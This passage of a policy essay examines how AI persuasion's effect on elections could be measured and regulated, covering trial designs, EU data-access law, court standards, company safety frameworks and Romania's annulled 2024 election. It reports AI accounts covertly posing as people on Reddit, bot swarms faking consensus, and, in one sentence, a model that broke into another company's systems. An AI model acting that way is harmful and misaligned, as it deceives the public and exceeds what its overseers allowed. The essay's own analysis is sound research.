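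The more alarming consequences are predictions, which Schroeder and colleagues explicitly call conditional. They expect swarms to join online communities, imitate their members and create the false impression that most people agree on something. In UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder calls this "synthetic consensus". Earlier operations give some reason for doubt. Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators were slow and expensive, and that AI would remove those limits.

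They also suggest that swarms could run millions of small experiments and spread whichever messages worked best. But if 10,000 people see each of two messages and about 1% click, the operators could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 percentage points or more, such as a rise from 1% to 1.4%. To find out which message won more votes, they would need far more people, and voting data they don't have. A swarm might therefore become very good at getting attention without anyone, including its operators, knowing whether it had changed an election.

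Everyone who reads a forum sees roughly the same apparent majority, so outside researchers would learn little by comparing readers of the same forum. They would have to compare whole forums, with the same loss of precision as in randomizing regions.

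## Measurements that evaluators and regulators could make

An AI company decides who gets each feature of its product and records who uses it, so it can run trials that outside researchers cannot. During an election campaign, it could withhold a feature from a random group of users and later compare them with everyone else. The feature might be candidate suggestions, sponsored answers, memory of earlier conversations or a newer model. This kind of holdout is the strongest measurement available because it involves real users in ordinary life and has no selection bias at the start.

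### Holdout groups run by companies

Suppose a company gives a feature to 5 million users and withholds it from another 5 million. If the company knew how all of them voted, the minimum detectable effect on a candidate's share would be

3 × 50 × √(2 / 5,000,000) ≈ 0.095 percentage points

The trial could then reliably detect an effect of 0.1 points, less than the 0.15 that would have reversed Arizona's result in 2020. But the company has to ask people how they voted. If 1% of each group answer, it has 50,000 answers per group, and the limit becomes

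3 × 50 × √(2 / 50,000) ≈ 0.95 percentage points

Even a 1% completion rate may be optimistic. The trial that removed political advertisements from Facebook needed about 260 invitations for each completed final survey, and at that rate the limit would be 1.5 points. If a survey before the campaign improved precision as much as it did for opinions of Trump in that trial, the limit with 50,000 answers per group would fall from 0.95 to about 0.36 points.

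To measure turnout, the company could use public voting records instead of a survey. If it matched 48% of its users to these records, as the Facebook researchers did, it could detect an effect of 0.14 points. Chatbot accounts often contain less identifying information than Facebook profiles, so the match rate might be much lower. Many users would also object to a company linking their private conversations to their voting history.

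At $5 to $20 per answer, the surveys would cost $0.5 million to $2 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. Withholding a profitable feature from half its users might cost far more, so the company would probably prefer a small holdout group. If it withheld the feature from one million of the 10 million users, the smallest effect it could detect with complete voting data would rise from 0.095 to 0.16 percentage points.

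Low response rates can also bias the result. Suppose the feature changes nobody's vote but makes one candidate's supporters slightly happier with the company, so that 1.02% of them answer the survey instead of 1%. In a tied race, the candidate's measured support would rise by about half a percentage point, no matter how many users were surveyed.

Held-out users can also get a similar feature elsewhere. If a third of them do, and it affects them as much as the tested feature would, the measured effect shrinks by a third and the trial needs more than twice as many people to detect it. A company that chooses which features to test may also avoid the ones it expects to look bad.

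### Recording who would have seen a message

An advertising trial loses precision when many people never see the advertisement, because researchers can't tell whom to leave out of the control group. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) solves this by recording which people in the control group would have seen the advertisement.

Advertising platforms normally hold an automated auction to decide which ad each person sees. When someone in the control group loads a page, the platform also runs a simulated auction that includes the withheld ad. If that ad wins, the platform logs a "ghost ad" but shows the person the winner of the real auction. Researchers can then compare people who saw the ad with people in the control group who have a logged ghost ad.

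The older solution was to show the control group a charity's advertisement, which somebody had to pay for. It also fails when an algorithm chooses the audience, because the people most likely to click on a charity's advertisement differ from those most likely to click on a shoe shop's. Ghost ads avoid both problems and also show what would have happened without the campaign, when a competitor's advertisement might have filled the space.

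Johnson and colleagues note that as few as 3% of eligible people may see a campaign. To be equally precise, a trial that compares whole groups then needs about 33 times as many eligible people as one that uses ghost ads. They tested a version of the method in which the platform predicts who will see the advertisement in both groups, because a website can refuse an advertisement that has won the auction. The test was with a sports retailer that advertised to people who had already looked at its products, and sales rose by 10.8% (t-statistic 3.45).

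An AI company could apply the same idea to answers. Suppose 8% of the 10 million users ask about the election, the same as the share of US adults in Pew's survey. When a held-out user asks, the company gives its ordinary answer but records that the feature would have suggested a candidate. With complete voting data, the company could detect an effect as small as 0.34 points on the users who asked by comparing only those users. If it compared all 10 million, that effect would have to be at least 1.2 points.

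Once the logging system exists, each additional trial costs almost nothing. But the method works only if the feature doesn't change who asks. If users hear that the assistant recommends candidates, more of them may ask about the election, and the people who ask in the two groups will no longer be comparable. Ghost records also help little with a texting campaign, where nearly everyone receives the message and the unknown is who would have replied.

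### Encouraging people to use a tool

Researchers can still use an *encouragement design* if a company refuses to withhold anything or they have no access to the company. In this design, everyone is free to use a tool, but a random half get a reminder or a free subscription.

Suppose 30% of the encouraged group use an AI voter guide, compared with 20% of the others, and support for a ballot measure is 0.3 points higher in the encouraged group. If the encouragement affects opinions only by getting more people to use the guide, then

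effect of the guide = 0.3 / (0.30 − 0.20) = 3 points

This is the effect on people who used the guide because they were encouraged to. They may be less interested in politics than people who would have used it anyway, so the effect on regular users could differ.

But the encouragement changes the behaviour of only one person in ten, so detecting the 0.3-point difference takes 500,000 people in each group. If the researchers could decide who used the guide, 5,000 would be enough. The company could send half a million reminders very cheaply. Offering half a million people a $20 subscription could cost outside researchers up to $10 million, before any surveys.

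A small side effect of the encouragement can also badly distort the estimate. If a reminder about the voter guide raises support for the measure by 0.1 points on its own, dividing by 0.10 turns that into a one-point error.

### Pooling many trials

Researchers can learn more by combining campaigns. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) combined 432 trials on Google's advertising network, with an average of 4 million users each. The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's site by 17% and conversions, such as purchases and sign-ups, by 8%. If the advertisements had done nothing, the chance of a result as strong as the one for conversions would have been below 1 in 10³⁹.

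A regulator or industry body could write a common protocol for AI campaigns. Each campaign would ask the same questions at the same time, register its trial before starting and report the result whatever it was. Suppose 100 campaigns each get 20,000 survey answers per group. Each trial would have a standard error of 0.5 points and could reliably detect only effects of 1.5 points or more. The average of all 100 would have a standard error of 0.05 points, so it could reveal an average effect of 0.15 points. The four million answers would cost $20 million at $5 each.

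The average says little about any particular campaign. Suppose it is 0.2 points and the true effects vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 95% of campaigns then have effects between −0.4 and 0.8 points. If one campaign's own trial gave an estimate of 1 point, the best guess would combine that noisy estimate with the average:

0.2 + (0.3² / (0.3² + 0.5²)) × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.41 points

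The true effect could still be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9 points. The campaign's managers might naturally prefer to report 1 point.

The average also leaves out campaigns that stay away from the protocol, and covert operations certainly would.

### Reporting how large an effect could be

Whatever design researchers use, they can make the result more useful with almost no extra work by avoiding the phrase "no effect". If the holdout with 50,000 survey answers per group, which has a standard error of 0.32 points, gave an estimate of 0.2 points, the result would not be statistically significant. A company could truthfully announce that it had found no significant effect on votes, and many readers would conclude that the feature was harmless.

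A report with an upper bound would instead read: "The feature raised the candidate's support by an estimated 0.2 points. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 0.8." Readers could see that the trial had not ruled out an effect five times as large as the one needed to reverse Arizona's result.

Researchers can use an *equivalence test* to check whether the effect is smaller than a limit they chose in advance. The effect passes if the estimate plus or minus 1.65 standard errors lies entirely within the limit. Here that range runs from −0.3 to 0.7 points, so the report could read: "Before the trial, the company set a limit of 1 point in either direction. The effect was within that limit." With a limit of 0.15 points, the same data would fail the test. Failing would mean only that the trial could not rule out an effect larger than 0.15 points.

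If the true effect is zero, a trial has a 90% chance of passing when the limit is about 3.3 standard errors. The number of people needed in each group is therefore

N ≈ 22 × (standard deviation / limit)²

or 55,000 for a limit of 1 point and 2.4 million for a limit of 0.15.

Equivalence tests also give companies a reason to run bigger trials. A company that only has to find "no significant effect" does best with a tiny trial. With 200 people per group, the standard error is 5 points, so the trial will probably miss all but very large effects. But the same trial can never pass an equivalence test with a limit of 1 point, so the company can't use it to show that its feature is harmless.

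The wording matters because companies publicize favourable results. After the first papers from Meta's 2020 election studies appeared, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that there was little evidence that key features of its platforms alone had meaningful effects on political attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. According to Tech Policy Press, some of the academics who ran the studies disagreed with the company's account. The claim is hard to dispute because it doesn't specify how large an effect must be to count as meaningful.

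An upper bound applies only to what the trial tested. A bound on the effect of six weeks of exposure does not establish one for six years, and a bound calculated from a biased survey is itself biased. A high bound may result from a small trial rather than a powerful chatbot.

### Indirect indicators

Regulators will often have no trial at all. They can still collect information about separate links in the chain from a message to a population-wide effect:

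| Indicator | What it helps to estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reach and spending | Share of people reached | Whether anyone paid attention or changed their mind |
| Replies, clicks and length of conversations | Share who engage | Whether they already agreed |
| Networks of linked accounts | Reach of covert campaigns | Accounts that investigators missed, and any influence on readers |
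| Audits of what assistants say about candidates | Direction and content of the message | Who asks, and whether they follow the advice |
| Capability tests | Effect on people who engage | How many people would engage outside the test |
| Incident reports | Which kinds of harm occur | How common they are |

None of the indicators in the table estimates the effect of AI persuasion, because none shows what people would have believed or done without the AI. Only capability tests use a control group, and only with recruited participants. These tests can also show how long the effect lasts if researchers question the participants again later. No indicator measures how much of the effect remains after the other side also tries to persuade people.

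Audits probably provide the most information for the money. An outside researcher can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times for a few dollars, without the company's permission. If it recommends one of two candidates in 55% of a thousand neutral requests, the standard error is 1.6 points and the tilt is unlikely to be due to chance. But the chatbot may answer real users differently, because it can draw on their earlier conversations or their wording reveals their politics.

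Incident reports are harder to interpret. If reports of AI impersonation double in a year, impersonation may have doubled, or people may have become better at noticing it. Engagement figures are precise, but they measure how much people interact with content rather than whether it persuades them.

Low reach can sometimes rule out a large effect without a trial. Suppose a covert campaign had reached 50,000 of Arizona's 3.4 million voters in 2020. Even if it had switched 5% of their votes, which would be remarkable, those 2,500 votes would have been less than half the number needed to reverse the result. The argument fails if journalists or chatbots repeat the campaign's claims to a much larger audience. High reach is much weaker evidence of a large effect, because millions of people can see a message without any of them changing their minds.

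### Four questions about any claimed change

Lai and colleagues provide a way to decide which claims about AI's effects are worth trying to measure. Their framework came out of a 2025 paper and workshop at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. One of them investigates influence operations for OpenAI but contributed in a personal capacity. They recommend that researchers answer four questions before starting a study:

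- How will they detect which material AI generated?
- What is the baseline for measuring change?
- Is the system they want to study fairly controlled, like a hospital or a court, or sprawling, like a society?
- What else influences the outcome, and how will the study account for it?

A company holdout answers most of these questions through its design. The company can tell from its logs who received the AI feature, so nobody has to guess from the text whether AI was involved. The control group provides the baseline and experiences the same debates and scandals as the treated group. By contrast, a claim that AI has reduced trust in democracy does badly on all four questions, partly because there may be no suitable survey from before generative AI.

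Lai and colleagues recommend breaking broad fears into narrower ones. For example, researchers could ask how many people failed to vote because AI gave them wrong information about polling places, instead of asking how AI affects democracy. They could survey people who had planned to vote, ask what information they consulted, and check whether it sent them to the right place.

Measuring how many people didn't vote because a chatbot misled them could be expensive, because it would take a very large survey to find enough of them. About 22 million Americans used chatbots for election information in 2026, and in one test, 5.9% of chatbots' answers about voting logistics contained errors that could mislead a voter. If a tenth of those users each asked one question about voting logistics, about 130,000 people got a misleading answer. A survey of 10,000 adults would include about five of them, and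 some of those five would have voted anyway.

### Who can get the data

Outside researchers can run audits and some encouragement designs themselves, but most of the stronger measurements require a company's data. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to some of the data held by platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

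Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) explains the process. Coimisiún na Meán is the Irish regulator, which handles most applications because most of the large companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Researchers can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. For internal data, they must apply through a national regulator and show that they

- belong to a research organization, which can include some civil society groups;
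- are independent of commercial interests and have disclosed their funding;
- need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, such as a threat to elections;
- can keep the data secure, and will publish their results free of charge.

The regulator has 80 working days, or about four months, to send the company a formal request or explain why it will not. It can extend this deadline. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers need a separate application for each platform and can't reuse the data for another project. They can't show it to peer reviewers either, which makes their results harder to check.

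The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists some of the most useful evidence that researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw, advertising prices and the results of A/B tests, the randomized trials that companies use to compare versions of a product. A researcher could therefore request the results of a holdout that a company had already run. But a company can reply that it has no such data, and a right to see data does not require it to run a new trial. Most A/B tests probably measure clicks or time spent, so even a successful request might reveal nothing about opinions.

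Nobody had obtained internal data this way by September 2026. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still not approved any by mid-September, according to a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Weller also described companies' catalogues of available data as superficial.

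Whether Article 40 covers chatbots is only partly settled. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and the additional obligations apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many ChatGPT conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI may still have to assess the risks of the chat function, because the law also covers "related systems". If regulators reject that argument, researchers could be left without access to the conversations most relevant to persuasion.

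OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT in the EU, which would provide evidence of their reach but not their effects. In an early test of access to data on AI-generated answers, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch has requested data on how Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, affect traffic to other websites.

Without a legal right to a company's data, researchers depend on its goodwill. Meta's 2020 election studies show how much they can achieve with it. According to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), the company did not pay the outside academics, and they did not answer to it. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta provided almost all the data the academics requested and did not try to influence the research, although some Meta employees were co-authors.

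Michael Wagner, a professor who was the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said they should not be a model for future collaborations. The phrase "independence by permission", which he discussed in an interview with Tech Policy Press, sums up the objection. A company that grants access for one study can refuse it for the next, perhaps when it has more reason to worry about the results.

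Munger (2025), in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, argues that platforms change so quickly that nobody can repeat the Meta2020 studies, so their precise estimates may not apply to the platforms people use now. He concludes that regulators should require companies to measure and disclose their own effects. That would produce evidence sooner, but the companies would be assessing themselves. A common protocol, outside auditors and access to the raw results would make their reports more credible.

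### Consent, deception and altered elections

Researchers could secretly run AI accounts on a platform without the company's help. A team at the University of Zurich did this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments while posing as people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the user being replied to from that user's earlier posts.

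Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The team told the AI model that the users had given informed consent. When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, many users were furious and Reddit threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but this advice was not binding. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

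The researchers had defended the secrecy by arguing that people would behave differently if they knew. Their concern was reasonable, since warnings and disclosures have substantially reduced persuasion in other experiments. But the study provided weaker evidence than its realistic setting suggests. A draft reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The researchers counted a change of mind when a user publicly reported one, and they did not randomly assign users to a human or an AI. People who post on that forum have also asked to hear the other side, unlike most voters.

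Researchers can get consent without revealing everything about a study. In Meta's advertising trial, people agreed to take part without knowing whether it would change their feeds. Participants in a chatbot trial could similarly agree to talk with AI systems that might try to persuade them, and learn the details afterwards. This would exclude people who refuse, and they may be harder to persuade. For most purposes, excluding them seems better than deceiving thousands of people about who is talking to them.

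Even with everyone's consent, a large trial could change the election that it studies. The number of votes changed is the number of people treated multiplied by the effect. Because small effects need such large samples, detecting them requires changing *more* votes:

| Effect on a candidate's share (points) | People treated | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 | 450 |
| 0.15 | 2 million | 3,000 |
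| 0.05 | 18 million | 9,000 |

A trial in Arizona's 2020 election that could detect a 0.15-point effect would have switched about 3,000 votes, more than half of the 5,229 needed to reverse the result. The election result would also have affected voters who didn't take part in the trial.

Researchers can reduce this risk by working in places where the race is not close or by studying issues that are not on the ballot. They could also have half the participants talk to a chatbot that argues for one candidate and half to a chatbot that argues for the other, then compare the two groups. If the chatbots are equally persuasive, their effects on the election result cancel out. The difference between the groups is also twice as large as it would be if one group had no chatbot, so the trial needs only a quarter as many people. But the chatbots may not be equally persuasive. In one experiment, Claude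 Sonnet 4.5 was more than twice as effective when it argued for liberal policies as when it argued against them.

A holdout carries less of this risk when the company was going to give everyone the feature anyway, because withholding it from some users reduces the number of votes the feature changes. The users still deserve to know that the company is studying their political behaviour, especially if it plans to link their conversations to voting records.

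## Standards of proof in current law and company policy

Most rules on AI persuasion don't require proof that it changed a vote. Some depend only on what a company or campaign did, such as whether it labelled an advertisement. Others depend on what a model can do in a test, or on what harm a company could foresee. Only a few require evidence of an actual effect, and courts have been inconsistent about how much.

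### Rules about conduct

Since October 2025, the EU's regulation on political advertising has required every political advertisement to carry a label that names the sponsor and the relevant election and states whether the sponsor targeted particular groups. The rules cover messages from political actors and any other advertisement that is "liable and designed to influence" a vote. A regulator can usually establish whether the rules apply from the message and the contract behind it. They would probably cover a campaign's texting chatbot but not an assistant's unpaid answer to a question about candidates.

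A rule that needs little proof can still have large effects. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU, saying the new requirements made it too difficult to offer.

US regulators have also punished AI persuasion without measuring its effect. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million for disguising where they came from. The agency had to show that he meant to cause harm, but not how many people stayed home. A jury later acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

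Consumer-protection law requires slightly more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is "likely to mislead" reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone bought the product as a result. In a 1973 case about tyre advertisements, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement had misled 10% or 15% of buyers.

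Researchers can measure effects of that size cheaply. Suppose 15% of the people who talk to an AI sales agent come away with a false belief about the product, compared with 5% of a control group. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is then about 30 percentage points, and the sample-size rule gives

N = 18 × (30/10)² ≈ 160 people in each group

But the FTC's powers cover commerce. They apply to a company's sales agent and generally not to a campaign's chatbot.

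### Election deepfakes and free speech

More than half of US states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Most of these laws require a label or restrict the material in the weeks or months before a vote. A 2024 California law banned deceptive material that was "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects" of a candidate. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, challenged it. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The same judge ruled that a second California law, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

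Minnesota made it a crime to spread a deepfake in order to hurt a candidate or influence an election. Kohls challenged that law too, but in 2025 an appeals court declined to suspend it, for reasons that had little to do with whether it is constitutional. The state had submitted an expert's statement about the dangers of deepfakes, but the judge excluded it because it cited two fake academic articles generated by the expert's AI model.

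In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court demanded proof of causation when it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the government usually has to show that the law is necessary to solve an actual problem. California relied on psychological studies, including one in which children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The court objected that most of the research showed only correlation, and that the effects were small and similar to those of other media. It said that because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

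The chatbot experiments provide better evidence than California had, because researchers randomized who talked to a persuasive chatbot and sometimes measured real actions. A state that wanted to restrict persuasive chatbots would still face similar objections. It would have to connect a shift in opinion after a ten-minute conversation to harm in ordinary life, and explain why it restricted chatbots but not campaign videos, which were about as persuasive in the 2025 experiments.

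More precise measurement might not help the state, either. Changing people's minds with an honest argument is not a harm that the state may prevent, so proof that a chatbot is very good at it would not justify a ban. The state would need evidence of something else, such as fraud.

The Supreme Court has accepted weaker evidence when a law protects voting itself. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), it upheld a Tennessee ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, although the state could not measure the ban's effect. According to the lead opinion, such laws had existed for so long that witnesses could hardly describe elections without them, which meant there was no control group. In a 2018 case, the court said it did not doubt that states may ban messages intended to mislead people about how to vote. A state could therefore probably punish someone who used a chatbot to spread a false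 voting deadline without estimating how many people missed the real one.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions that must all be met. Someone must sell or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The system must have "the objective or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *Chapter II*, a guide to this part of the Act, says that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and that no safeguard or consent makes a banned practice lawful.

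Material distortion has a demanding definition. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take one that they would not otherwise have taken. A randomized trial can't settle that for any particular person, but it can show how likely it is that the AI made the difference. If a share c of the control group takes some action, compared with a larger share t of the treated group, and the AI put nobody off, then

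probability that the AI caused a given person's action = (t − c) / t

Suppose a deceptive chatbot raises the share of people who hand over their savings from 1% to 5%. The probability that it caused any given victim's loss is then 4/5, or 80%. If a chatbot raises a candidate's support from 50% to 51%, the probability that it caused any given supporter's choice is 1/51, or about 2%. The probability exceeds one half only if the chatbot more than doubles the rate, a test that some US courts have used in cases about drugs and chemicals. Political persuasion would almost never pass this test, even when it was strong enough to decide an election.

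However, regulators do not have to prove that the ban's conditions were met for each person. Because the ban uses the word "objective", instructions to deceive people may be enough, even if the deception has not yet worked. Under European Commission guidelines, regulators need to show a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm, which is much easier than estimating the effect.

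Another reason the ban fits scams better than campaigns is that the Act's examples of significant harm are mainly damage to people's health or finances, and it is unclear whether voting for a different candidate counts. Most marketing is also outside the ban, since *Recital 29* states that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The Act treats systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" differently, classifying them as high-risk because of their purpose. The classification brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, although the EU has postponed them.

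### Foreseeable risks

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess every year the risks their services pose, including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. A company that fails to do so can face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

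The words "or foreseeable" mean that the law can apply without anyone having measured an effect, but the law sets no minimum size for that effect. The rough calculation for a large US campaign's chatbot put the effect between 0.0001 and 0.074 percentage points of support across the electorate. A company could cite the low end to justify doing very little, while a regulator could cite the high end to demand more. Neither could prove the other wrong, so a dispute is likely to be about whether the company did its assessment carefully.

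For the most capable AI models, the EU relies partly on a voluntary code. Developers who sign the *Code of Practice* (2025) can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, although following it does not prove compliance. Signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, wrote a hypothetical policy to show how a developer might follow the code. That policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion may target large populations or a few powerful decision-makers.

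The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the code as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds" for each risk. But each company chooses its own thresholds. According to METR, the code requires at least one tier of risk beyond what the company's models can already do, but does not specify how to define the tiers. Two companies with equally persuasive models could therefore both follow the code and make different decisions about safeguards.

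### What a test result triggers at AI companies

Companies had begun to set their own thresholds before any law required it. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Such a framework usually names a dangerous capability and describes how the company tests for it and what happens if a model has it.

Google DeepMind has the most explicit rule on manipulation among the three leading developers. It introduced the rule in September 2025, and the current wording is in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

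The company also sets an *alert threshold*, a result meant to warn it before a model reaches the critical level. If a model crosses this threshold, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level, the company must add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before public release. The framework recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, on the grounds that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

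Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does not define "substantially" as a number of points, and it describes the whole manipulation level as exploratory. Google DeepMind (2026) described tests that randomly assign people to a model or to a comparison without AI, then measure their beliefs and behaviour. These tests can show whether a model changes beliefs in a conversation, but not whether the result would be severe harm across a society. That also depends on how many people would talk to the model and how long the effect would last, so that part of the decision has to be a judgment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

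The threshold can also become less restrictive as other companies' models improve. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If a competitor has already released an equally manipulative model with few safeguards, releasing another probably adds little risk.

OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion and removed it. Its original framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and rated each from low to critical. A model was rated critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, quotes this definition and argues against the removal. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk.

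Under OpenAI's old rule, a model's persuasiveness was medium if it roughly matched typical human writing, such as an average news article, and high if it was comparable to that of a figure who could change opinion across a whole country. By 2026, AI had outperformed elite debaters in text conversations. If the old rule had still applied, OpenAI might therefore have had to decide whether its newer models were too persuasive to release.

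OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among its risk categories in February 2025, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it two months later. Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions.

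OpenAI did not specify which criteria persuasion failed, but one was probably the definition of severe harm. An AI system that changed the result of a national election would not meet it unless the new government caused deaths or economic damage on that scale. Persuasion might also fail the requirement that risks be measurable, because OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and in the petition experiments the models that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that got people to act.

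OpenAI did not make persuasion one of its "research categories" either, which are the risks it studies because it may track them later. Under this framework, no result on a persuasion test would by itself stop a release. OpenAI instead relies on banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigating misuse. It has replaced a standard based on capability with one based on conduct, which is easier to apply to a customer who breaks the rules than to an effect that nobody intended.

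*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again, after one of its models broke into another company's systems and another model approached the critical level for cybersecurity. Neither reason involves persuasion. On September 1, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code, under which it agreed to assess harmful manipulation, even though its own framework leaves persuasion out.

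Anthropic makes a similar division. Its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which was followed by a later version in July, concentrates on the catastrophic risks that the company considers most important and leaves some legal duties to other documents. According to Anthropic's list of its commitments, a separate compliance framework from December 2025 covers harmful manipulation and sets out tiered evaluations of models' capabilities. Anthropic wrote that framework partly to comply with California's SB 53, but the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and swaying an election is not one of those kinds. The European code is therefore a more likely reason for including manipulation.

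### Romania's annulled election

In the most drastic decision so far about online persuasion, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election without an estimate of how many votes had changed. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had rated an outsider, had won the first round on November 24 with 22.9% of the vote. The court ruled on December 6, two days before the runoff, when Romanians abroad had already begun to vote.

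The court relied largely on intelligence reports that the president had declassified two days earlier. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, and $381,000 in payments from one account to people who promoted Georgescu. He had declared no campaign spending. The court concluded that undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI had manipulated voters and denied the candidates equal opportunities.

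Romania's election law sets a stricter test, providing for annulment when fraud could change who wins or which candidates reach the runoff. The court had already confirmed the first-round result on December 2. Four days later it annulled the election on its own initiative, under its general constitutional duty to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure.

Georgescu finished 350,641 votes ahead of Marcel Ciolacu, who came third. If Georgescu's extra voters would otherwise have stayed at home, the campaign had to win him at least that many votes, or 3.8% of the total, to get him into the runoff. That effect would be enormous compared with those in the advertising trials. A trial with about 2,200 people in each group could have detected it, but only if somebody had randomized who saw the videos before the election.

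The contest for second place was far closer, with Elena Lasconi beating Ciolacu by 2,740 votes, or 0.03% of the total. If the TikTok campaign took 2,740 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it decided who faced Georgescu in the runoff. Detecting an effect of that size on Ciolacu's share would take an experiment with more than 30 million people in each group, but Romania has about 18 million registered voters.

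The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, responded in January 2025 with a report on when courts may cancel elections. It accepted that online breaches of election rules could justify annulment, but only in exceptional cases where they may have affected the outcome. It also said courts should set out their evidence precisely and not rely solely on classified intelligence, which the public cannot check. The US vice president, JD Vance, dismissed the evidence for the annulment as an intelligence agency's flimsy suspicions. Lasconi, who had a good chance of winning the runoff, also condemned the decision.

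It was also unclear who had paid for the campaign. The Romanian news site Snoop reported in December that the National Liberal Party, one of the country's main parties, had funded a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. If so, part of what looked like a foreign operation was domestic, and its help to Georgescu may have been accidental.

The court's defenders could point out that candidates must declare their funding regardless of how many votes it wins, and that a hidden campaign leaves no control group, so requiring an estimate of its effect would reward whoever hid it best. The court also had very little time, because removing a president after the runoff would have been much harder than repeating the election. These arguments justify punishing the breach better than they justify cancelling over nine million votes, so the lack of any estimate matters more here than it would for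 a fine.

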